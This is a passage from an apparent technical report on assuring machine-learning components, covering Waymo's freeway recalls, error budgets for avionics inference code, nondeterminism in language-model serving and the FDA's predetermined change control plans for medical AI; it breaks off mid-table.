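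The year's main problem occurred at the edge of the domain, when an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit on 20 April. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, but it slowed down and drove on, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, it narrowed the domain the same day, using weather rules and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood.

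#### Closed freeway lanes

Bloomfield and Rushby count freeways among the easier places for self-driving, but closed lanes are an exception. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases in which Waymo cars entered freeway construction zones in April and May. In Phoenix, six cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes on a single day. Waymo attributed the Bay Area cases to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

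Waymo suspended freeway driving and began updating its software on 16 June. The new version was better at recognising construction zones, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be inside one. Freeway driving restarted on 25 June, and passenger rides returned gradually from late July.

The remedy failed within months. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 5 November three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident, a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". A DMV spokesperson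 told KQED that the incidents had followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026).

Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all five areas that had them, although the order covered only California. It issued two recalls of 4,488 vehicles each. One concerned cars that did not stay stopped for police directing traffic by hand, which Waymo had fixed before it filed the recall. The other concerned closed lanes, and at the end of November Waymo's only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways.

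Waymo says that the autumn incidents caused no collisions or injuries, but eleven entries are too few to be reassuring. If the entries were independent, 11 without a collision could not rule out, at 95% confidence, a collision rate of nearly one in four.

A closure changes few of the conditions that engineers usually list. The road is still a freeway, and the light, weather and speed limit may be the same as the day before. Waymo can mark planned closures on a map, and it improved this mapping after the spring incidents, but a map cannot include a closure that nobody has reported or a patrol car that has just begun to hold back traffic. Out-of-distribution detection offers little help, since any car that drives on city streets regularly encounters cones, signs and lane markings. The car has to detect the closure with its cameras and other sensors, so it depends on learned perception to find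 the edge of a domain that exists partly because learned perception is unreliable.

The restriction that both Waymo and the DMV resorted to, no driverless freeway trips, avoids this circularity because a car can determine from a map and its position whether a route includes a freeway, without interpreting images. Engineers can enforce a boundary this coarse with conventional software, but it also excludes all the freeway miles the cars would have driven safely.

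### Smaller domains with their own guards

Bloomfield and Rushby propose dividing a domain into micro-ODDs, each small enough to have its own conventionally engineered guard, a component that can override the learned system. They argue that a single guard for all conditions may brake hard for harmless objects or intervene too late. In dense traffic, forward-looking radar linked to emergency braking may be enough. On a highway, the guard needs to detect objects further ahead, perhaps using cameras and conventional software to interpret the images, and can respond by reducing speed. Engineers would draw the boundaries of each micro-ODD to suit what its guard can reliably detect, so they need not match categories such as "city" or "night".

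Another component, the detector, recognises the current micro-ODD and selects the guard. It is the weak point of the proposal, because the chance that the car meets a hazard unprotected is at most the chance that the detector selects the wrong guard plus the chance that the right guard fails. Better guards cannot reduce the chance of selecting the wrong one. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the detector's task "rather simple" and think it might not need machine learning.

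That seems reasonable for telling a highway from a traffic jam, since a map and the car's speed are nearly enough to do it, but it is less convincing for a closed lane. If "freeway with a lane closure" were a micro-ODD, the detector would have to recognise the closure before it could select the guard. Otherwise, the highway guard would have to handle cones and workers in the lane. On Route 101, a guard that slowed for any unexpected obstacle might have reduced the danger to workers without recognising the lane closure, but only if it could detect the workers far enough ahead at freeway speed.

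## Assuring the inference code apart from the learned function

A deployed network combines a learned function, the mapping from inputs to outputs that its weights define, with inference code, the ordinary software that computes that mapping on a particular machine. When a network fails to recognise a closed lane, the cause may lie entirely in its weights, while the inference code works correctly.

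Engineers can write down exactly what the inference code has to do, although nobody can write down what a runway looks like in fog. A network with millions of weights still repeats only a few simple operations, mostly weighted sums, and the code reads the weights as data. Reviewers can therefore trace each line of code to an operation. They can also check the code's output for any input against the output of the trained network on the computer that trained it. This comparison needs no labels, so engineers can repeat it on as many images as they can collect.

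### The W-shaped process

Conventional avionics development follows a V-shaped process. Engineers work down from the requirements to the code, then back up through tests of the code, the equipment and the whole system. EASA's *CoDANN II* (2021) traces the W-shaped version for machine learning to a 2020 report by EASA and the company Daedalean.

In the first stage of the W, engineers collect the data, train the network and measure its performance on separate test data. They then freeze the weights and write an exact description of the trained network. In the second stage, they turn that description into software or hardware under the standards that already govern avionics, DO-178C for software and DO-254 for hardware. In its March 2024 guidance paper, EASA asks them to set a tolerance for differences between the trained network's outputs and the program's, to check how every conversion affects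 behaviour, and to rerun the test data on the finished program.

Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that engineers cannot establish that an implementation is faithful to the trained network by checking one item at a time. If they split a network between a processor and an accelerator, for example, each part might meet its own requirements while the combination behaves differently from the trained network. The draft standard leaves the choice of tools and methods to the applicant, and EUROCAE does not plan to publish the supporting information until June 2027.

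The separation reduces rework when the hardware changes. Under EASA's paper, a developer who moves an approved network to a new processor must repeat the second stage but can normally reuse the evidence about data and training.

### What the description must fix

The network's description has to be precise enough for someone to implement the network without consulting the people who trained it. It leaves out everything that matters only during training. In *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025), Valot, Fabre and colleagues at Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA distinguish four levels of detail.

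| Level | What the description fixes | What can vary without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The mathematical operations and how they connect | The function itself |
| 1 | The number formats, and what happens when a result is out of range | With 8-bit integers, 127 + 1 may become −128 or stay at 127 |
| 2 | The order of every addition and multiplication, and the approximations used for functions such as the exponential | How rounding errors build up |
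| 3 | The registers and arithmetic units that carry out each step | Whether intermediate results keep extra digits |

The order of arithmetic operations can change the result because computers round. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, the representable numbers around 100 million are 8 apart. If a program calculates 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 from left to right, it gets 1. If it adds the 1 to −100,000,000 first, the 1 is lost to rounding and the total is 0. A compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, can also cause smaller rounding differences. It may keep an intermediate result in a register with extra digits or move it to memory, which rounds it.

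In ordinary practice, according to *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (Valot et al., 2023), the training software exports the network to an exchange format and separate deployment software imports it. ONNX, one of the most widely used formats, specifies the mathematics of level 0, but Valot and colleagues found that some of its definitions lack critical details and that it does not cover out-of-range results. They also had to alter the exported networks before any code generator could process them. One network had recurrent layers that none of the generators supported, so the researchers rebuilt it by hand in SCADE, a commercial design tool with its own code generator. Each of these steps could introduce an error, so engineers must review it or use a tool whose reliability they have established. A working group called SONNX has begun to define a safety-related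 profile of ONNX with more exact definitions of the operations.

Developers could aim for a program that matches the trained network to the last bit. Valot and colleagues consider this too costly, because engineers would have to reverse-engineer the training software, and since that software changes regularly, the result would apply to only one version. Developers could also repeat the whole verification on the flight hardware and correct whatever fails. Valot and colleagues propose a third method, which allows the program to differ from the trained network within a calculated limit.

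### A budget for numerical error

Suppose a classifier gives an image a score of 2.31 for "No Entry sign" and 2.10 for "no sign", and the implementation can shift each score by at most 0.05. In the worst case the scores become 2.26 and 2.15, which leaves the ranking the same. The ranking cannot change whenever the gap is more than twice the largest shift. If the scores were 2.31 and 2.25, the worst case would be 2.26 and 2.30, and the program might report the wrong class.

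Engineers can apply this rule to a whole test set. Suppose the network classifies 97% of images correctly and the requirement is 95%. If it classifies 1.2% of all images correctly with a gap of 0.10 or less, the program is guaranteed to classify at least 95.8% correctly. If such images make up 3%, the guarantee falls to 94%, below the requirement, and the engineers need more precise arithmetic or a better network.

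Limiting how much each output may change is stricter than comparing overall accuracy. Two programs can each classify 99% of images correctly and still disagree on almost 2% of them if their mistakes are on different images.

Valot and colleagues derived similar budgets for networks that output a quantity. If the code shifts each output by at most 0.01, for instance, the average absolute error cannot rise by more than 0.01. They tested two helicopter networks, one that estimates the aircraft's weight and another that calculates the loads on it. Several performance requirements applied to each, and the strictest set the tolerance. They then ran the networks in different number formats and recorded the largest difference from the trained network:

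| Number format and machine | Weight network (tolerance 0.008) | Load network (tolerance 0.015) |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, server | 0.0000007 | 0.0000003 |
| 32-bit floating point, generated C code on an embedded processor | 0.0000007 | 0.0000007 |
| 16-bit integer, server | 0.0004 | 0.002 |
| 16-bit floating point (FP16), server | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| 14-bit integer, server | 0.002 | 0.01 (fails) |
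| 16-bit floating point (BF16), server | 0.02 (fails) | 0.01 (fails) |
| 12-bit integer, server | 0.02 (fails) | 0.03 (fails) |
| 10-bit integer, server | 0.03 (fails) | 0.1 (fails) |

At 32 bits, the errors were more than 10,000 times smaller than the tolerances, even on the embedded processor. The errors quickly reached the tolerances as precision fell, but the number of bits alone did not determine the result. FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits, but BF16 keeps fewer digits to gain a wider range, and it failed on both networks. The two failures with errors of 0.01 appear to be within the tolerance of 0.015, but Valot and colleagues give these errors to only one digit and may have rounded them down.

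These are the largest errors observed in 4,288 test inputs for the weight network and 2,000 for the load network, not proven limits. If the inputs were independent, testing 4,288 without a breach would support only the conclusion, at 95% confidence, that fewer than about one input in 1,400 causes a breach. EASA's objective for evaluating the finished program calls for the same test data as before, and Valot and colleagues warn that this may not be enough to verify an implementation. More inputs are easy to add because they need no labels, and testing a million without a breach would lower the figure to about one in 330,000.

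### When a proof does not carry over to the program

A formal proof about a network usually treats its weights and outputs as exact numbers, so the program that runs may not have the property that was proved. For example, in exact arithmetic the function f(x) = (x + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 equals x, so f(x) is provably at least 1 for every x between 1 and 2. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the first addition rounds x away, and the program outputs 0 for every x in that range.

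Such extreme numbers are unlikely in a trained network, but small errors can invalidate a property that holds only narrowly. Engineers might prove that a collision-avoidance network always scores "turn left" above "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close. If the two scores differ by only 0.0000001 at some input, errors of 0.0000007 in each could reverse the ranking.

To close this gap, engineers can prove that the scores always differ by more than twice the implementation's largest error. This requires a bound on that error for every input the proof covers, including inputs nobody has sampled. For the collision-avoidance hybrids, which store the table's advice wherever the network's advice differs, engineers can instead check every state by running the flight code on the flight processor.

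### Simple code from a simple generator

Machine-learning compilers merge, reorder and rewrite operations to make networks run faster, so their output can be hard to match to the original network. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues, 2025) describes TVM, one such compiler, as unsuitable for avionics because its many transformations make traceability difficult and users cannot control them closely. A fault in such a compiler might affect only certain layer sizes or rare values, so the compiled program could pass most tests.

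ACETONE, a tool from ONERA, generates plain C code instead. *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues, 2026) describes how it reads a description of a trained network and turns each layer into a block of code from a template. The blocks run in a fixed order and use memory allocated in advance. A reviewer can match each block to its layer, and an analysis tool can calculate a limit on the running time, which matters because a system can fail if a correct answer arrives too late. ACETONE produced one of the two 32-bit programs that ran the load network on the embedded processor, and both kept within the tolerance.

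This simplicity makes the code slower. For a network based on GoogLeNet, an image classifier, the calculated limit on running time on one processor core was 29 billion cycles per image, or 29 seconds at a billion cycles per second. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues extended ACETONE to divide the work among four cores, but this reduced the limit by only 8%, because two early layers account for about 83% of the time and the extended tool does not split them.

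They then measured the code on a four-core chip and again found a gain of 8%. The cores slowed each other considerably while loading the input, and one later step took far longer than usual in one of ten runs. The study allows for such interference with a safety margin instead of analysing it in detail. The timing tool could not model this chip either, so the calculated limits are for a different ARM processor. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues have therefore shown that the method works but have not established a running-time limit for the machine they tested. ACETONE also handles only networks without feedback loops, which excludes the weight network, and the memory on the board limits the size of the networks it can run.

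### Accelerators

Accelerators are chips that carry out many multiplications at once. EASA's existing hardware guidance covers FPGAs, whose circuits engineers can configure for a particular task, but not the special features of graphics processors (GPUs), such as very complex interference between their parts and internal scheduling that can vary between runs. EASA's 2024 paper says these features need their own guidance. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that aviation was not yet ready for dedicated accelerators.

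An open design would at least let engineers examine the hardware. The Versatile Tensor Accelerator (VTA) is an open-source design that engineers can load onto an FPGA, but it depended on TVM, whose developers no longer support VTA. Faure-Gignoux and colleagues, of Airbus and ONERA, wrote a separate compiler. It pads each matrix with zeros to a suitable size, cuts it into blocks of 16 by 16 numbers and encodes the blocks for the chip. Each step produces an intermediate result that a reviewer can inspect. They have tested the compiler with LeNet-5, a small image classifier, but only on simulators of the accelerator, not yet on a physical chip.

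The VTA also stores inputs and weights as 8-bit integers, and both helicopter networks failed at 10 bits. EASA's paper addresses this by returning any optimisation that changes a network's behaviour to the first stage, where engineers reduce the precision and verify the 8-bit network itself. The second stage then only has to preserve that network's behaviour. An exact match is also easier with integers, because the order of additions does not affect the total as long as no result goes out of range.

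### Errors that faithful code repeats

The weight network's estimate differed from the true value by at most 0.55 on its test data. The code added at most 0.0000007 to that error, nearly 800,000 times less, so better code would not noticeably improve the estimate. Likewise, the Boeing collision-avoidance network that failed to turn away from an oncoming intruder would make the same mistake even if the code reproduced the network exactly.

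This limits how much the second stage can add to the prior confidence that a component contains no dangerous fault. If engineers are 99% confident in the inference code but only 50% confident in the learned function, their confidence in the whole component cannot exceed 50%. Engineers can develop inference code to Level A because the existing software standard covers that level, but EASA initially limits the learned component as a whole to Level C.

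## Frozen weights and deterministic inference

A proof about a collision-avoidance network, or a measured error for a helicopter network, applies to one particular set of weights. It remains useful in service only if two premises hold. The first is that the weights are frozen, meaning they do not change after testing, so the component in use is the one engineers examined. The second is that inference is deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same output, so engineers can replay a failure and repeat a test. Neither premise implies the other, because a network with frozen weights can give varying outputs, and a network that retrains itself every night can be repeatable during the day.

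Engineers can easily check that the weights are frozen by comparing a checksum of the weights file in the vehicle with that of the file they tested. A checksum is a short number that almost certainly changes if any part of the file does. Engineers also need to know where the file came from. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA expects developers to document how they produced each version, from the raw data through the training runs, so that investigators can trace an anomaly to its cause.

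### Learned and learning systems

The FAA's July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes learned AI, which stays the same in operation, from learning AI, which keeps changing. The agency avoided the more common terms "offline" and "online" learning because readers might take "online" to mean connected to the internet.

Developers can finish assuring a learned system before release and then monitor it in service. They may record operational data and train a new version on it, but they must assure that version before anyone uses it. A system that keeps learning changes during operation, so nobody can examine each version. Engineers would have to assure the learning itself by showing that no data the system is likely to encounter could make it unsafe. The FAA warns that such a system might learn something inaccurate and lose the safety it had when it was approved.

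Learning in service also divides the operating evidence among versions. If 1,000 aircraft carry one frozen version and each flies 3,000 hours a year, the fleet gathers three million hours of experience with that version each year. If each aircraft adapts to its own flights, there are soon 1,000 versions, none gaining more than 3,000 hours a year, and the count of hours restarts whenever a version changes.

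The first approvals cover only learned systems, whose weights are frozen before deployment. In 2024 the FAA thought internationally agreed methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible within three to five years. It expected work on systems that keep learning in service to remain basic research for more than three years, and suggested that these systems might need new regulations, such as repeated certification. The draft standard from SAE International and EUROCAE also excludes learning in service, so they can treat a deployed model as software that either qualifies or does not.

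### Why identical weights can give different outputs

Some variation in a large language model's output is deliberate. The model produces text one token (a word or part of one) at a time. It calculates a score for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random, favouring high scores. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should always produce the same text, but on most commercial services the text can still vary.

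The unplanned variation comes from rounding, which can also make inference code differ from the trained network. When graphics processors (GPUs) divide the work differently, they add numbers in a different order, which can change the rounded total.

Suppose a GPU keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If one core adds them in order, 1,230 + 4 makes 1,234, which rounds to 1,230, and adding the second 4 gives 1,230 again. If a second core adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,230 + 8 = 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

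*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, disputes the common assumption that the order varies because cores finish at unpredictable moments. Its test multiplies the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and gets identical results each time. Some GPU operations depend on which core finishes first, but a language model uses none of them when it generates text.

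Thinking Machines Lab attributes the variation in answers to batching. A server processes several users' requests in a batch because GPUs run most efficiently with a lot of parallel work. Each core can compute whole sums when the batch is large, but when it is small the software splits each sum among several cores so that none are idle, which changes the order of the additions. Batch size depends on how busy the server is. The server would give the same answers if it received exactly the same set of requests again, but a user cannot see or control what everyone else is asking.

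### Eighty answers to one prompt

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight language model, at temperature zero. Each answer was 1,000 tokens long. The model gave 80 different answers, the most common of them 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

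Both are true, so the variation did no harm at that point. The researchers then rewrote the operations that add long lists of numbers so that each always adds in the same order, whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical.

The fix slows the model. In a separate test with a smaller model on one GPU, 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix, and 42 seconds after the researchers improved one operation.

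Two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, have since adopted the approach. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-42* that SGLang's deterministic mode processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second when working through a fixed set of requests. When only one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer, all 11 had to use the slower code, and output fell from 931 tokens per second to about 415.

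Their alternative generates tokens at full speed and then recomputes them in groups of fixed size, which fixes the order of the additions. The server releases the tokens that match. If a token doesn't match, the server goes back to the last matching token, keeps the recomputed token that follows and resumes from there. When one request in 11 needed a repeatable answer, this method produced 911 tokens per second.

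The method works because mismatches are rare, but a single one can change the rest of an answer. When Gond and colleagues compared 512-token answers from an 8-billion-parameter model with reference answers to the same prompts, hundreds of tokens usually matched. After the first difference, most answers diverged almost immediately, because the model chooses each token based on the ones before it.

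### Near-ties

Rounding can change a language model's choice of token, like a sign classifier's output, only when the top two scores are almost equal. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small language model in a 16-bit number format, first on single texts and then on batches of 32. Batching changed 62 of the 32,640 token choices (0.19%), and the top two scores differed by less than 0.05 in every case. In a 32-bit format, no choices changed.

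If each token had an independent 0.19% chance of changing, a 500-token answer would have about a 61% chance of containing at least one change. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also retrained models to widen the gaps, which made near-ties less common but did not remove them. The share of answers to mathematics problems that differed between single and batched runs fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, and accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

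Their most awkward finding for testers is that the effect of batching depended on text length. With 512-token texts, batching had no effect at any batch size they tried. With 384-token texts, it shifted more than half of the score gaps in batches of 8 and 16, but none in batches of 32. A tester who tried only 512-token texts would wrongly conclude that the system was deterministic.

### What determinism is for

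Engineers can avoid the batching problem on a flight computer by processing one image at a time with code that fixes the order of every addition. The problem can return if one network finds candidate objects and a second examines them all in one batch, because the number of candidates changes with the scene. Engineers can prevent that by fixing the batch size and filling any empty places with dummy data.

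*The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the random seed makes sampling repeatable, but that removing variation in the arithmetic also requires deterministic operations and batch-independent serving. Thinking Machines Lab notes that even then, a different GPU or library version may change the result. A record of the tested version therefore has to cover the inference code, libraries and processor as well as the weights. If the platform changes, EASA requires an analysis of the effects, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues.

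Statistical testing does not require determinism. The calculation that 3,000 failure-free demands support a target of one failure in 1,000 also works for a component that fails at random, as long as the tests reproduce the conditions of use. For a model on a shared server, those conditions include the server's load.

Engineers need determinism mainly for diagnosis. If a failure disappears when they rerun the input, they cannot tell whether their repair worked or the batch size changed. To replay a failure, they also need the exact input and any state the system carried over from earlier inputs, so EASA's guidance covers recording data for accident investigations. In testing, determinism means that running the same image 3,000 times counts as only one demand.

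### Nearly identical inputs

Deterministic inference guarantees the same output only for identical inputs, and a camera on a moving vehicle almost never takes the same picture twice. A deterministic network can detect a sign in one frame and miss it in the next, even if a person could see no difference between them. The adversarial examples that Katz and colleagues found for ACAS Xu came from networks whose outputs were fully repeatable. Repeatability also helps an attacker, because an altered image that causes an error in one copy of the network will cause the same error in every copy of that version.

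### When the world changes

A frozen network keeps what it learned in training even as its operating conditions change. Suppose a taxiway-sign detector misses 0.1% of painted signs and 5% of signs with a new illuminated design that was absent from its training data. If airports switch 2% of their signs to the new design each month, after a year 24% of signs have it and the overall miss rate has risen to about 1.3%.

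The FAA requires developers of learned systems to consider the conditions a product will meet throughout its life. If conditions later move outside that range, the agency would handle the change as it would for a conventional system, through its continued operational safety programme, which monitors aircraft already in service.

The procedure may be the same, but the change is harder to notice. Engineers who design an altitude hold write down the speeds and weights they assume, and can compare them with a new aircraft's. Nobody wrote down the corresponding assumptions for the sign detector. A missed sign also leaves no trace in the detector's output, so engineers need another source, such as a map of the airport's signs, to find the misses. In a sample of 1,000 images of signs, they would expect one miss at the start and about 13 a year later, enough to see the trend. If the target were one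 miss in 100,000, the same sample would be far too small to show that the miss rate had risen to ten times the target.

### Carrying evidence over to a new version

Retraining can correct drift, but it creates a new learned function. When engineers change conventional code, they trace which requirements the change affects and repeat the relevant tests. Retraining can alter every weight, so they cannot confine the effects to the images they meant to fix. How much of the old evidence still applies depends on what it was evidence of:

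| Evidence about the old version | Use for the retrained network |
|---|---|
| Hazard analysis, safety requirements, operational design domain | Still valid if the system's purpose and surroundings are the same |
| Labelled test images | Reusable for new tests, if they still resemble current conditions and developers have not used them to choose between versions |
| Review of the inference code | Still valid if the network's structure, number format and processor are the same |
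| Numerical error measurements and formal proofs | Engineers must repeat them, because they depend on the weights |
| Operating experience | Applies only as far as engineers can show that the two versions behave alike |

The restriction on test images matters because a developer who trains 20 versions and releases the one with the best score has partly selected for luck on those images. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, extend the principle to the written assumptions and guarantees that connect a learned component to the rest of a system. They want these to have their own versions, updated as the model, its training data and the evidence from operation change.

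Operating experience is the most valuable item in the table and the hardest to transfer. One argument relies on replay. Engineers run both versions on inputs recorded in service and count how often their outputs differ. An image on which the new version is wrong is either one that the old version also got wrong or one on which the two differ, so

P(new wrong) ≤ P(old wrong) + P(outputs differ)

If the old version was wrong on 0.02% of images and the new version differs from it on 0.5%, the new version is wrong on at most 0.52%. That bound is 26 times the old error rate, but people can tighten it by examining only the images on which the versions differ. In a million recorded images, there would be 5,000 of these. If the old version made 200 errors, and the new one corrects 120 of them and introduces 70, the new total is 150.

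The new version is then better on average, but the 70 new errors might all involve the same sign at the same airport, where the old version made no errors. Replay works best for a component that only gives alerts. If the network steers, a different output puts the vehicle in a different position, so the recorded images no longer show what it would have seen.

A developer could instead argue from the development process. If ten successive versions from the same team and method have contained no dangerous fault, and nothing else is known, the chance that the eleventh contains none is 11/12, or about 92%. But a clean operating record shows only that no fault has caused a failure so far. A gap in the shared training data could affect all ten versions without having caused an accident yet.

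Without such arguments, the count of operating hours restarts from zero with each version, so frequent updates require much more testing. Suppose an airline flies 1,000 aircraft for ten hours a day and retrains a component every month. Each version then flies 300,000 hours. Under Bloomfield and Rushby's rule that testing supports about ten times as many hours of use, each version needs 30,000 hours of failure-free testing, or 42 test machines running for a month. The rule also assumes the 95% prior confidence that is hard to justify for a neural network. The FAA recognises that developers can update a learned system only as often as they can assure the updates.

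## Locked algorithms and pre-approved changes in medical AI

Makers of medical AI have to assure each new version of a retrained model, and US law also requires a regulator to review every significant change. Most makers responded by not changing their models after release. Since December 2022, federal law has allowed the regulator to approve certain changes in advance.

### Why makers lock their models

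The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices by three main routes. Most AI devices take the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the predicate. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk go through De Novo classification. The riskiest devices need premarket approval.

A later change to a 510(k) device requires a new submission if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it makes a major difference to the intended use. The regulation's examples of significant changes, which include changes in materials, chemical composition and energy source, suit an implant or a pump better than a neural network. Retraining changes a model's answers for some patients, and the maker can't predict which patients.

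These rules don't forbid a device that learns in use, but one that retrained itself every night might need a new submission after each update. Makers therefore sell locked algorithms, which give the same output for the same input because they do not change in use. According to *AEGIS*, a proposal for overseeing medical AI after release, the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with machine learning by June 2026, and these are generally locked.

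Locking keeps the maker's evidence valid, but it preserves the model's faults. Software that reads skin lesions from one camera stays limited to that camera, even if the maker later finds that it works equally well on newer phones. Changes in patients, clinical practice and equipment also gradually reduce a fixed model's accuracy. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, a study of European law, reports that the cost and paperwork of a new assessment often lead makers to keep a static model anyway.

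Some makers do go back to the regulator when they change a device. The consultancy Innolitics counted 86 AI devices authorised between April and June 2026 (*Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos*, 2026). Twelve had used the Special 510(k), a route for changes to a maker's own device, to alter things like the model's outputs or the patients it covers.

### What goes into a plan

The maker of a device can submit a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) with it, listing changes it intends to make later. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can make those changes without another submission. The FDA proposed the idea in 2019 and explained how to write a plan in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). Both that guidance and the August 2025 version of the same title recommend three parts: a description of the planned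 changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their impact.

#### The description of modifications

The manufacturer lists each planned change and the reason for it. The manufacturer also states how often updates will come, whether they will be installed manually or automatically, and whether every device will receive the same one. The FDA recommends limiting the list to a few changes, each specific enough to test. Suitable changes include retraining on new data of the same type, supporting more scanners, adding a few inputs such as the patient's age, and improving results for a subgroup of the patients already covered.

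The FDA checks that the planned changes keep the device within its intended use. It also generally expects them to stay within the indications for use, which specify the conditions and patients the device is for. If the maker later wants a change that the plan does not cover, the ordinary rules determine whether it needs a submission.

#### The modification protocol

The protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. The maker must set the protocol's acceptance criteria before the retrained model exists. The FDA checks that the test patients will resemble the people who will use the device, that developers cannot see the test data during training, and that the statistical methods suit the criteria.

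The maker should compare each new version with both the original device and the version before it. If a plan let every update be two percentage points less accurate than the previous one, accuracy could fall ten points over five updates without any update failing a test. Applying the same limit to the comparison with the original keeps the total loss to two points.

If a retrained model fails a criterion, the protocol should commit the maker to recording the failure and keeping the existing version in service. The maker may repeat the test only if an investigation finds that the failure was unrelated to the plan. A change that passes can still fall outside the plan if the maker departed from the protocol. In one of the FDA's examples, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings has to use a different reference standard from the one it specified, so it needs a new submission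 even though the plan listed the change.

#### The impact assessment

Here the maker sets out the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect. For example, support for new scanners and retraining for higher sensitivity might each be harmless alone but together raise the false alarm rate on the new scanners. The FDA checks that the tests in the protocol address the risks the maker has identified.

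The assessment has no acceptance test of its own, so any weaknesses should emerge during the FDA's review. The agency can ask for revisions, and if problems remain, it can still authorise the device once the maker withdraws the plan. Changes to the device then follow the ordinary rules.

If a maker departs from an authorised plan, its device generally becomes legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA can seek to seize it or obtain an injunction. But the agency does not review the test results before each update. The maker keeps them in its quality system, the procedures and records that device makers must maintain.

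### A monitor that learns to predict

The FDA illustrates the scheme with six hypothetical devices. One monitors intensive-care patients' heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan for this device allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as its sensitivity (the share of unstable episodes it detects) stays within a set margin of the original device's.

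The FDA leaves the numbers blank, but suppose the original device detects 90% of episodes and the margin allows a loss of three percentage points. The maker tests both versions on 1,000 episodes. The original detects 900. The retrained version detects 890, missing 30 that the original caught and catching 20 that the original missed. The measured loss is one point, and the upper limit on the true loss, at 95% confidence, is about 2.2 points. This is within the margin, so the change passes if false alarms have also fallen significantly. In a test of only 100 episodes with the same proportions, the upper limit would be about 4.7 points and the change would fail.

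In the FDA's second scenario, the retrained model has the same sensitivity and false alarm rate as before, but can also predict instability before it begins. The maker wants to add prediction to the device's indications for use, which requires a new submission because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. Prediction also creates new hazards. A nurse may treat a patient who is about to become unstable differently from one who already is, and a false prediction could lead to unnecessary treatment.

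### What stays fixed when the model changes

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) replaces the premise that the component does not change with the weaker premise that it changes only within tested bounds and for the same intended use. The maker must produce new evidence for each version, and the FDA expects the same information that a new submission would have contained.

The main difference with pre-approved changes is that the regulator reviews the update method in advance instead of inspecting each new version before it reaches patients. In return, the maker commits to its criteria before it knows whether its model can meet them. Keeping the intended use fixed also preserves much of the hazard analysis, which depends more on what clinicians do with the output than on the model's weights.

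To guard against gradual drift between devices, the 2022 law also requires a maker that uses a device with a change plan as its predicate to compare its product with the version the FDA originally cleared, without any changes later made under the plan. Otherwise, makers could establish equivalence to a version whose test results the agency had never seen.

Predetermined change control plans can in principle cover models that update themselves, and the FDA suggests limits on how far these updates can go. The plans can also cover updates that differ between hospitals, although the evidence for each version would then come from only one hospital.

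### A real update, tested on the same patients

Fibresolve analyses chest CT scans to help doctors distinguish idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause, from similar diseases. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update made under Fibresolve's pre-approved change plan. The study has authors from IMVARIA, which makes Fibresolve. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second network that also takes the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and it uses version 1 when those details are missing.

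The update had to meet the original statistical targets of sensitivity above 30% and specificity above 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the system correctly classifies. The plan also required both figures to be no more than ten percentage points below version 1's. The researchers ran both versions on the 300 patients from the study that had supported the original authorisation.

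| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom the system identified, out of 83 | 34 (41.0%) | 37 (44.6%) |
| Patients without the disease whom it correctly classified, out of 217 | 188 (86.6%) | 191 (88.0%) |

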